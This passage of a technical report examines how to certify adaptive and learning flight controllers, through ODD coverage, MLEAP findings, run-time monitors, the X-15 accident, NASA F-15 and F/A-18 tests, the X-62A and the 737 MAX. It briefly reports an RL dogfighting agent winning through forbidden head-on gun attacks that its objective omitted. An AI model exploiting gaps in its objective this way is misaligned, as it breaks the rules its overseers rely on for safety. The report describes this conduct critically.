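Where no complete table exists, developers at least need to know which parts of the operational design domain (ODD) they have tested. They usually divide the range of each condition into intervals, called bins, and count the combinations of bins that contain a test.

Counting each condition separately can greatly overstate how much a team has tested. Suppose height and speed are each divided into ten bins, and a team runs ten tests in which the aircraft flies faster the higher it is. Every height bin and every speed bin contains a test, but the team has covered only ten of the 100 combinations. The number of combinations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with ten bins each give 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to test at one per second.

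*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce this number before testing. Developers first merge conditions that describe much the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining conditions depend on one another, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, divide what remains into bins, and look for bins without a test.

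They applied the method to VCAS, with 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time to closest approach and nine for the previous advisory:

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

The intruder stayed level in all their scenarios, so they gave its vertical speed a single bin. They did the same for the previous advisory because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 192,000 combinations.

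They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not come close in the time available. The own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a conflict means coming within 100 feet vertically. With *t* seconds left, only intruders within 100 + 53*t* feet of its altitude matter, which is about 630 feet at ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416.

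Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but the data covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%, compared with 3.36% before the removals. The low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier scenarios were not designed for it. The result is useful because it lists the empty bins, which developers can turn into new tests.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction is conservative and discards no combination relevant to safety. I doubt this for two reasons. First, VCAS uses a separate network for each previous advisory, so a single test in a bin leaves eight of the nine networks untested there. Second, encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart are harmless only if the system does not intervene. In Bak and Tran's horizontal example, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path until the system turned it back.

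Stefani and colleagues state that a covered bin shows only that someone ran a test there, not that the system gave the right advisory. Other inputs in the same bin might produce a different advisory. For a camera-based system, two pictures could fall into the same bins for height, light and distance and still look quite different.

### What MLEAP found

EASA started the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find methods that developers could use to meet its objectives for trained systems. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells a formal verification tool, tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, camera inspection for aircraft damage, and ACAS Xu. The conclusions, published in May 2024, are the contractors' own, not EASA's.

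In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and experts still had to interpret the results. The basic reason is that measuring how well data represent the world requires already knowing the extent and distribution of what is in it. Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. Developers may have to include extra examples of a rare event so that a network learns it, but the data then no longer reflect how often it happens.

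Statistical bounds on generalisation gave precise results for networks of moderate size but inconclusive ones for deep networks. Some popular measures predicted better performance where it was worse. Galibert and colleagues also warn against relying on a single accuracy figure. A 95% target for damage detection, for example, does not distinguish between a system that misses one dent in twenty at random and one that misses every dent in one part of the aircraft.

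The report found that engineers can mostly prove only local robustness properties, except for networks with few inputs. Most formal tools were academic, although some industrial ones were appearing. The report recommends combining formal methods with statistical tests, since proofs give firm answers about small regions and tests sample much larger ones less conclusively. Numalis has a commercial interest in formal methods, but the report openly describes their limits.

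### Limits at run time

A safety net corrects mistakes that engineers found before the flight. Run-time assurance also deals with mistakes that nobody found. A simpler, verified program watches the aircraft while the network controls it, and takes control away when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. (Pilots flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with limits of this kind around its learned controllers.)

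Suppose a network controls an aircraft's descent, and the aircraft must never go below 500 feet. The design has three parts:

1. A monitor measures the height *h* in feet and the rate of descent *v* in feet per second.
2. A switching condition determines when the network must lose control.
3. A fallback, here a simple pull-up, slows the descent by 16 feet per second every second.

The switching condition has to leave enough height for the pull-up. Assume that one second passes between the measurement and the start of the pull-up. The network is still in control during that second, so the engineers assume the worst, which is that it steepens the descent as hard as the aircraft allows, also by 16 feet per second. The aircraft then loses *v* + 8 feet during the delay and (*v* + 16)²/32 feet during the pull-up. The monitor must therefore switch when

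*h* − 500 ≤ *v* + 8 + (*v* + 16)²/32.

At 50 feet per second, the right-hand side is about 194 feet, so the switch happens at 694 feet. Switching there leaves the fallback enough room to stop the descent at or above 500 feet. The argument does not depend on how the network makes its decisions, so it would apply equally to a learning system that changes in service. Few other guarantees still hold after the software changes.

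#### What remains open

The guarantee depends on the measurements. If the height reading can be 50 feet too high, the switch must happen 50 feet earlier.

The monitor also causes false alarms. Suppose the network would level off gently at 520 feet, slowing the descent by 8 feet per second every second. From 50 feet per second, this takes 156 feet, so the network would begin at 676 feet. The monitor would already have taken control from the network at 694 feet, even though the flight would have been safe. A more cautious margin causes more of these interventions. Designers also need a separate condition for returning control to the network, or control may switch back and forth near the limit.

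The fallback may itself be unsafe. Pulling up is the right response when the ground is too close, unless another aircraft is directly above. In Bak and Tran's example, a monitor could have rejected the turn and kept the aircraft flying straight, but if the intruder then turned as well, flying straight could cause the collision. Engineers have to show that the fallback works in every situation where the monitor might use it, and some combinations of hazards may have no safe fallback.

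A monitor also protects only against hazards that someone listed. One that enforces a height of 500 feet does nothing about a 600-foot radio mast missing from its database.

Monitoring is much harder for a network that interprets pictures. The height monitor compares a measurement with a limit, but when a detector misses an aircraft, no measurement crosses a limit. Software can check whether a picture resembles the training pictures, as Cima and colleagues require, but that check can also be wrong. A radar would help with aircraft it can detect.

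#### The switch from the pilot's seat

A pilot on board experiences the switch as a sudden pull-up that nobody commanded. A pilot who does not know the reason for it may think it is a malfunction, and the natural response is to push against it. The display therefore has to show immediately what is flying the aircraft and which limit caused the change. After the recovery, the pilot also needs to know whether the network will resume control by itself.

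Making the pilot the fallback would not work in this example. At 50 feet per second, the aircraft takes less than four seconds to descend from 694 feet to 500. A startled pilot may need about 20 seconds to recover, and in that time it would descend 1,000 feet. To leave that much room, the monitor would have to hand over to the pilot well above 1,500 feet, long before anything appeared wrong. Pilots would then get so many unnecessary handovers that they might well switch the system off.

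Designers also have to decide whether the pilot can override the fallback. A run-time limit blocks the aircraft instead of only warning the pilot, which is what the test pilot in Zhang and colleagues' interviews objected to. If the pilot can override the limit, the guarantee holds only until they do. Without an override, a wrong limit or a faulty sensor can cause the fallback to take control from the one person who can see that something is wrong.

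## Flight tests and accident investigations

Aircraft have flown with self-adjusting controllers since the late 1950s, when the US Air Force tried them on F-94 and F-101 jets. Neither jet could reach conditions extreme enough to show how useful the controllers were, so in 1959 the Air Force ordered a self-adjusting controller for the X-15, a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 could climb above 350,000 feet before gliding back to land about 12 minutes after release.

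A flight like that is very hard to control with fixed gains. Near the top there is almost no air, so moving the tail has almost no effect and the pilot steers with small rockets. A few minutes later the aircraft falls into dense air at several times the speed of sound, and the same tail movement has a violent effect.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. An electronic model calculated how the aircraft should respond, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 compared the model's rate with the measured rate and multiplied the difference by the gain to move the tail.

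A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model closely. The MH-96 therefore raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, the first sign of instability, and lowered it when the trembling passed a preset level. It worked without measuring speed or altitude, and its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The gain had to fall as the tail became more effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the aircraft starts to oscillate when the gain multiplied by the tail's effectiveness exceeds 10. If the effectiveness is 20, the gain can be as high as 0.5. If the aircraft then falls into denser air and the effectiveness doubles to 40, the gain must drop to 0.25. Until the controller reduces it, the gain will be twice the new limit and the aircraft can oscillate.

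The MH-96 could change one gain for each axis (pitch, roll and yaw), and it used the gains to determine when to bring in the steering rockets. People had fixed everything else, including the model, the permitted level of trembling, and the highest and lowest gains. Before the first flight, they lowered the whole range of gains because the filter they had added to stop the tail from resonating caused new oscillations.

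Pilots liked the MH-96. Their ratings were much the same as for the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight, and better in thin air and during re-entry. One X-15 pilot called it "vastly superior" in those two conditions, and wrote that it left him time to check his instruments and to sightsee. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, point out that the adaptive systems flown by then were experimental or prototype and that nobody had seriously tried to optimise them, so a better adaptive system than the MH-96 may have been possible.

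However, the gain was usually not at its intended level. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements could all look like trembling, so the MH-96 reduced the gain when it should not have. Gain that was too high was more dangerous. During re-entry, play in the mechanical linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had become dense enough to require a lower one.

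On two flights the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the flight that NASA illustrates, the pilot had made a fairly modest pitch command with some roll. The aircraft used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and because the pitch gain was high, the pitch command used all their available movement and left none for roll. The gain changer should have detected the resulting oscillation and reduced the gain. But large, slow signals had already driven the electronics to their limits, which hid the smaller oscillation, so the gain changer raised the gain further.

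### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 and Adams ignites the rocket |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system; the disturbance lasts nearly three minutes |
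| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight data computer and the instruments |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks further than planned, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:01 | Ground control tells him that his heading is good |
| 10:33:05 | He changes to direct control of the steering rockets, using the left-hand stick |
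| 10:33:39 | He says that the aircraft feels "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive at 45 degrees |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to oscillate and swings the tail surfaces to their limits at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The aircraft broke up less than five minutes after release, and Adams was killed. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

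The arcing started the accident, not the MH-96. It came from an experiment that nobody had tested for high-altitude conditions, because management did not require such tests for equipment it considered not "flight critical". But the aircraft had already come out of the spin when the oscillation began, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. NASA's 1971 report identifies the oscillation as the same problem that had caused the two earlier losses of roll control.

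The same report nevertheless calls the system's reliability in flight "excellent". Over the 65 flights, only two lasting component failures affected its performance, and maintenance staff found eight others that did not. These counts are accurate, but they exclude the fatal oscillation because no component failed. The gain changer worked as designed, but its input signal no longer contained the information it needed. This instability occurred on three of the 65 flights, or about one in 22.

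### The pilot and the control room

The accident board suspected that Adams was prone to vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and installing a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Their finding doesn't rule out disorientation in the last minute, but they had other explanations for what he did.

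The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams had switched it to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. When he took the left-hand stick, his inputs made sense for the ordinary mode but not for the one he had selected. He also apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96, as he was supposed to before flying with that stick. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

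These were pilot errors in a narrow sense, but Adams had several malfunctions to manage at once, a full programme of experiments, and no reliable backup for his instruments at that altitude. The flight controller also kept telling him that he was on track, even though the controllers had seen their data turn erratic one minute after launch and one of them had reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Two seconds after Adams first reported the spin, the next transmission was a request to put away an experiment and turn on the camera.

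Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had abandoned the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because more than two minutes passed between the first warning lights and the spin. Abandoning the mission depended on somebody deciding that the adaptive system and its instruments could no longer be trusted. Adams, the controllers and the designers each had part of the evidence, but none of them had all of it in time.

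### Replaying the accident with a newer controller

Forty years later, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether modern control theory would have saved the aircraft. They built a computer model of the X-15, reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight.

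The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and entered a spin. The MH-96's gains oscillated as they had in 1967. Two events did not match the real flight. The wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability they could prove by Lyapunov's method. It starts from gain scheduling, measures more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, and adds learned corrections. When a tail surface reaches the limit of its travel, the controller works out how much of the error comes from that limit and learns only from the rest. This addresses a weakness of the MH-96, whose gain changer gave false readings when signals hit their limits. With the new controller and the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

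The simulation by Dydek and colleagues doesn't support their claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. They chose the 80% loss because it could produce something like the accident, and the new controller's design explicitly assumes failures of that form. In the real flight, the arcing disturbed the whole electrical system, including the instruments. The simulated "pilot" was a simple formula that steered the aircraft back towards its planned path, so it could not misread a display or forget a switch. The study does show that the MH-96's behaviour was a flaw of that design, and that a better adaptive controller could have withstood at least one severe failure that the MH-96 could not.

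### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA returned to the idea with a modified F-15, using a neural network that learned in flight and was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the team let the network learn in real time while the flight control system imposed failures on the aircraft.

An ordinary controller provided most of the control, and the network added corrections. According to slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer, the part of the network for pitch had only seven weights, applied to signals such as the pilot's command and the error in pitch. Each weight changed in response to the remaining error. People had set limits on the weights and had also set dead zones, ranges of error too small to cause learning. A dead zone stops the network from learning sensor noise but also leaves small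 errors uncorrected.

The team simulated two kinds of failure. In one, the computer froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. If each stabilator contributes one unit of force when the pilot pulls back, two working stabilators produce two units of pitch, and their rolling effects cancel. With one frozen, the pilot gets only one unit of pitch and an unwanted roll. The controller has to learn to command more pitch and to cancel the roll with other surfaces.

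To simulate the other failure, the computer changed how strongly the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The F-15 needed this response to be stable in pitch, so changing one number in the software made it less stable. The computer could also change the number back, which makes such a test much safer than testing with real damage.

Pilots flew close formation and tracked another aircraft in a 3 g turn, with the network on and off. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Engineers group the ratings into levels, roughly "satisfactory", "acceptable with more work" and "barely controllable". The project aimed to improve handling after a failure by one level.

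The results were mixed. With the frozen stabilator, learning generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to develop pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's late corrections make the motion worse. With the destabilising failure, the network improved the stability margins and the aircraft followed its model more closely. The network also kept changing its weights as the pilot manoeuvred.

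#### Two learners on one aircraft

Nguyen cites the F-15 oscillations as one reason engineers cannot treat the pilot as outside the system. Pilots adapt too, and if the aircraft responds sluggishly, a pilot starts moving the stick further within seconds, usually without thinking.

As a deliberately crude example, suppose damage halves an aircraft's roll response. The pilot doubles the size of the stick movements at the same moment as the controller doubles its gain, so the response becomes ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, twice what the pilot wanted. The pilot then halves the stick movements and the controller halves its gain, which returns the response to ½. If both keep correcting fully and simultaneously, the aircraft will alternate indefinitely between responding too little and too much, although either correction alone would have been exactly right.

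The solution in this example is for either the pilot or the controller to adapt more slowly. A designer can slow the controller, but then the pilot of a badly damaged aircraft waits longer for help. Nobody can set how quickly the pilot adapts, which varies with skill, fatigue and alarm. A stability proof that treats the pilot's commands as given in advance does not cover this case, because the commands depend on what the controller is doing.

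### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

In its next series, NASA tested how much learning was worth having. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes three adaptive designs that were added to the same non-adaptive controller on an F/A-18. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. The second kept the same parameters but updated them by a more elaborate rule, and the third added another parameter in each axis. With so few parameters, an engineer can plot every value the controller learned during a flight and check whether it makes sense.

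The first tests reduced the aircraft's damping in pitch and roll. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues then tried failures that coupled the two axes, so that a roll command also disturbed the pitch. With these failures, handling improved from Level 2 with the ordinary controller to Level 1 with the most complex adaptive one. The adaptive controllers also helped when the left stabilator was frozen. More complex controllers generally handled better, but they would also need more verification.

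These comparisons depend on how good the ordinary controller is. Adaptation will look more valuable than it is if the ordinary controller is poor, and it may have little to add if that controller is very good. Miller, in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, reports that the ordinary controller gave good handling on the undamaged F/A-18, with some noteworthy deficiencies.

Ratings also miss some of the pilot's effort, since a pilot can give two aircraft the same rating after working much harder in one of them. Hanson, Schaefer and Burken therefore used two further measures, which roughly capture how large the pilot's stick movements are and how much of the time the pilot is making them. They also proposed a scale for nuisances, meaning changes that are not dangerous but would annoy a pilot in an aircraft with nothing wrong with it.

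How an adaptive controller behaves on an undamaged aircraft matters more than its small share of these tests suggests. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, warns that a controller that can make rapid changes after damage could also make a healthy aircraft unflyable if its software malfunctions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that damage only adaptation can overcome happens once in 100 million flight hours, and that the controller saves the aircraft half the time. It then prevents one loss in 200 million hours. If it also destroys a healthy aircraft once in 100 million hours, it causes two losses for each one it prevents. A test programme devoted to simulated damage can measure the benefit quite well, but it collects almost no evidence about a harm that rare.

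Engineers have since used adaptive control within tighter limits. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes flights of an algorithm designed for NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket. The algorithm scales the total gain of a conventional autopilot up or down, much as the MH-96 did, but it is added to a conventional design that engineers have already analysed. They could test it repeatedly on the F/A-18, which is impossible on a rocket that flies only once.

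### The X-62A and agents trained in simulation

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that research software can fly it. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, it carried software agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent fights a very large number of simulated battles, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

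In a simulated air combat contest in August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It won partly through head-on gun attacks, which the rules for training flights forbid because of the risk of collision. The agent met its objective, which did not include those rules.

Before an agent could fly against a real aircraft, the team had to turn the rules that human pilots follow into limits that software could apply. Two safety pilots were on board the X-62A and could switch the agent off. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, first defensively and then in more aggressive set-ups. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.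 DARPA said that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the agent during these dogfights, but did not say who won.

The 21 flights are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter in demanding manoeuvres, which many engineers had doubted because a simulator never matches the aircraft exactly. They are much weaker evidence of safety. Even if every flight had tested identical software and none had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. In fact, engineers revised the learned agents between flights.

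The safety pilots' inaction is also hard to interpret without knowing what would have made them act. A pilot may tolerate a strange manoeuvre because the aircraft has plenty of height, or take over during a sound one because it looks alarming. A published list of each time software limits overrode the agents would be better evidence about safety than the absence of a pilot takeover.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot on board, and tested it against a real aircraft on the third flight. The US Air Force's prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. With no safety pilot on board, any safeguard has to come from software or from a person on the ground who sees only what the data link provides.

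### The 737 MAX and the expected pilot

Software that does not learn can also surprise its users. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a conventional software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle properly at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false high reading.

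In a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how such a design could have passed its safety assessment. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It graded this failure as "major" in the normal flight envelope because it assumed that pilots would recognise it, pull back on the column, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the problem continued.

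The grade depended entirely on the assumption that pilots would respond in time. A design may rely on a single sensor if the resulting failure is only "major", but not if the failure is catastrophic because pilots might not respond in time.

Boeing had checked the assumption in a simulator, where engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it but did not simulate the faulty sensor. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one clear problem to solve, the accident crews had to work out which of many warnings mattered. The NTSB looked at the two accident flights and at an earlier flight of the Indonesian aircraft, which had the same fault but landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

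The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider the effect of all the alerts a failure can produce and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once for each genuine high-angle event, and never commands more than the pilot can counteract with the column. In December 2020 Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in assessments of significant design changes. The FAA's 2024 guidance on verifying crew response is part of the same set of corrections.

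It is still difficult to say what counts as a realistic crew response. An average response time is not enough, because the danger comes from the slowest responses. If 95% of crews respond within ten seconds and the aircraft is lost after fifteen, the assessor needs to know whether the remaining 5% respond in time, but a simulator study with 20 crews would include perhaps one of them.

### When the behaviour itself changes

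After the 737 MAX accidents, assessors can at least specify a better test, in which they fail the angle-of-attack sensor, let every resulting alert sound, and watch what ordinary crews do. MCAS responds the same way each time it receives the same signals, so the result should apply to every aircraft of the type.

An assessor testing a learning controller would first have to decide which version of the malfunction to simulate, because aircraft with different histories have different controllers. Crew training has the same problem, since a memorised procedure relies on the failure looking much as it did in the simulator.

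The pilot also loses some signs that something is wrong. X-15 pilots felt uneasy because the MH-96 automatically cancelled the small trim changes from which a pilot can normally tell that the landing gear or flaps have moved. NASA considered it an advantage that pilots usually did not notice electronic failures. A pilot noticed one of the two lasting failures that affected performance.

Suppose ice builds up on one wing, and holding the aircraft level needs one more degree of aileron each minute. A pilot flying by hand feels this almost at once. A controller that can apply ten degrees by itself will keep the wings level for ten minutes and then reach its limit, so the pilot first notices trouble when the aircraft has begun to roll and the controller can't correct it any further. An ordinary autopilot can also mask a growing problem, but crews can learn how it behaves and where its limits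 are, and it masks fewer kinds of problem than a controller that adapts well.

Switching the system off may not help either. Pilots are usually told to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Adams should have done so. But a pilot who has flown a damaged aircraft for twenty minutes with the controller compensating has not felt how the damage affects its handling, and would have to take over an unfamiliar aircraft just when the controller is malfunctioning.

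The redesigned MCAS suggests a partial answer, which is to set a fixed limit that keeps a learning controller from commanding more than the pilot can overcome. Assessors could then test crews against the worst command within that limit without predicting what the controller will learn. They would still have to test sudden changes and oscillations within the limit, because the F-15 showed that a pilot can get into trouble even when the controls stay short of full travel.

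### How much a few flights can prove

The third X-15 had completed 64 flights before the accident. An analyst who knew only that none had ended in a loss could have claimed, with 95% confidence, a loss rate no higher than about 4.6% per flight. At 12 minutes each, the flights totaled about 13 hours, far too few to demonstrate compliance with even the limit for minor failures. The two brief losses of roll control were much more informative than the 62 uneventful flights, because they revealed the mechanism that later destroyed the aircraft.

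Adding test pilots does not solve this. Suppose one crew in 50 would respond wrongly to a certain failure. If six test pilots who are no better than those crews each fly the failure five times, the chance that all 30 attempts go well is about 55%. Real test pilots would do better, because they have practised the failure in a simulator, know it is coming, and meet it at a safe height where they can switch it off. An airline crew would meet it once, without warning, perhaps at night near the end of a long duty.

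Flight tests are far more useful for disproving a claim than for establishing a low failure rate. One flight can show that a network can cause roll oscillations, which no simulation had settled for the F-15. Engineers get the most from a short programme when they choose flights likely to expose a weakness and publish the ones that did. To find out how ordinary crews respond to an unexpected failure, researchers have to test many more people than any flight programme can include, in a setting where a wrong response hurts nobody.

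## Experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers

In a simulator, researchers can give many people the same problem, change one thing at a time, and let participants make mistakes. People who work with self-learning software have to predict what it will do, notice when it is wrong and correct it in time. Most experiments so far have instead measured whether pilots and controllers like the software's advice and follow it, which is easier to measure.

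### Losing track of automation

Pilots had trouble following automation long before any of it used machine learning. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with flight management computers, which have many modes, or settings that determine what a command does. On some airliners, for example, a pilot who enters "33" gets a 3.3-degree descent in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in another, which is about four times as steep at a typical approach speed. The computer can also change mode by itself. *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft* (Javaux, Masson and De Keyser, 1994) lists the difficulties that Sarter and Woods described: anticipating mode changes, working out how they affect earlier instructions, and forming an accurate idea of how the automation works.

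Javaux and colleagues illustrate the danger with a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet in February 1985. The autopilot held the left wing down to compensate but could not use the rudder, and the aircraft kept slowing. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. The US investigators blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his reliance on the autopilot, but noted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Javaux and colleagues put more of the blame on the design, because the autopilot acted independently without giving the crew adequate feedback.

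Supervising a system also tends to reduce a person's situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues from 30 years of research that as automation becomes more reliable and extensive, its supervisors become less likely to know what they need to when they have to take over. She cites a review that found 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding or working with the automation.

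People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley analyzed 37 studies and found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested. She cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

Endsley expects trained software to make these problems worse. It has no readable rules, so users have to work out its strengths and limits from experience, and often get them wrong. Its advice also influences the person who is supposed to check it, because people tend to start from a recommendation and look for evidence that supports it. If the software changes, through learning in service or an update, the user's idea of it becomes out of date. (Endsley also argued that AI was not very intelligent, which describes the systems of 2023 better than today's. The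 other problems get worse as the software gets better.)

She argues from research on earlier automation and did not test her account on pilots using trained software. Her account also does not mean that people cannot supervise. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, point out that the report usually cited for the claim that people are bad monitors called them poor *passive* monitors. Designers can therefore improve monitoring by giving people something to do.

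### Advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft are going to pass too close together, usually within five nautical miles at the same height when at cruising altitude. Around 2000, Eurocontrol investigated software that suggested solutions, but controllers never accepted it, according to *Machine Learning and Cognitive Ergonomics in Air Traffic Management* (2018).

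Controllers may reject good advice simply because they would have done something else. The MUFASA project tested this without any trained software by showing sixteen controllers their own earlier solutions to conflicts, disguised as advice from a computer. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than they did with advice that did not match their own solutions. In another experiment, researchers trained a separate network on the solutions of each of twelve novices. These networks predicted a novice's choices better than networks trained on the whole group, and worked best for novices who solved the same conflict consistently.

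MAHALO, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, combined personal advice with explanations. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that proposed a new heading for one aircraft whenever a conflict arose. They could accept the proposal, adjust it or choose a different solution. The proposals came from three sources:

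- a personal model that imitated the controller's own solutions;
- a group model, which was a network trained on many controllers' solutions;
- an optimised model, which used reinforcement learning to tune a conventional conflict solver and ignored the controllers' preferences.

The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. A second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and a third included both the diagram and a text explanation, which gave the separation the advice was meant to achieve. Each controller saw every combination of source and display in two conflicts, making 18 runs.

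| Trial | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Average change to the advised separation, in nautical miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, paths crossing at 68° | Optimised, ahead of personal and group | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
| Italy, paths crossing at 134° | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, paths crossing at 68° | Personal and optimised, ahead of group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
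| Sweden, paths crossing at 134° | Personal and group, ahead of optimised | Largest for optimised |

The source of the advice had a large effect on agreement. It accounted for about a third of the relevant variation in the first Italian trial and about three fifths in the second Swedish one (partial eta squared, calculated here from the published statistics). But the direction of the effect was inconsistent, and personal advice did not always do best.

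The personal models were probably part of the reason. Westin and colleagues had only six solutions per conflict from each controller, too few to train reliable personal networks, so they built these models from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far. In the first Italian trial, controllers using the simplest display even rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice.

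The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it appeared about 20 seconds into a run, with a target separation of about 7 miles between aircraft. In Sweden it appeared after more than 90 seconds, with a target of more than 10 miles. The Italian controllers may therefore have liked the early advice and small turns rather than the optimisation itself.

Westin and colleagues found no main effect of explanation, and ratings tended to fall as the display showed more. They suggest that a controller who likes to keep aircraft 7 miles apart will object to advice aiming for 10 miles once the display shows that figure. To explore this, they compared controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised advice with those whose was further from it. In one Italian trial with the fullest display, the median change to the advised separation was zero in the first group and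 2.57 miles in the second.

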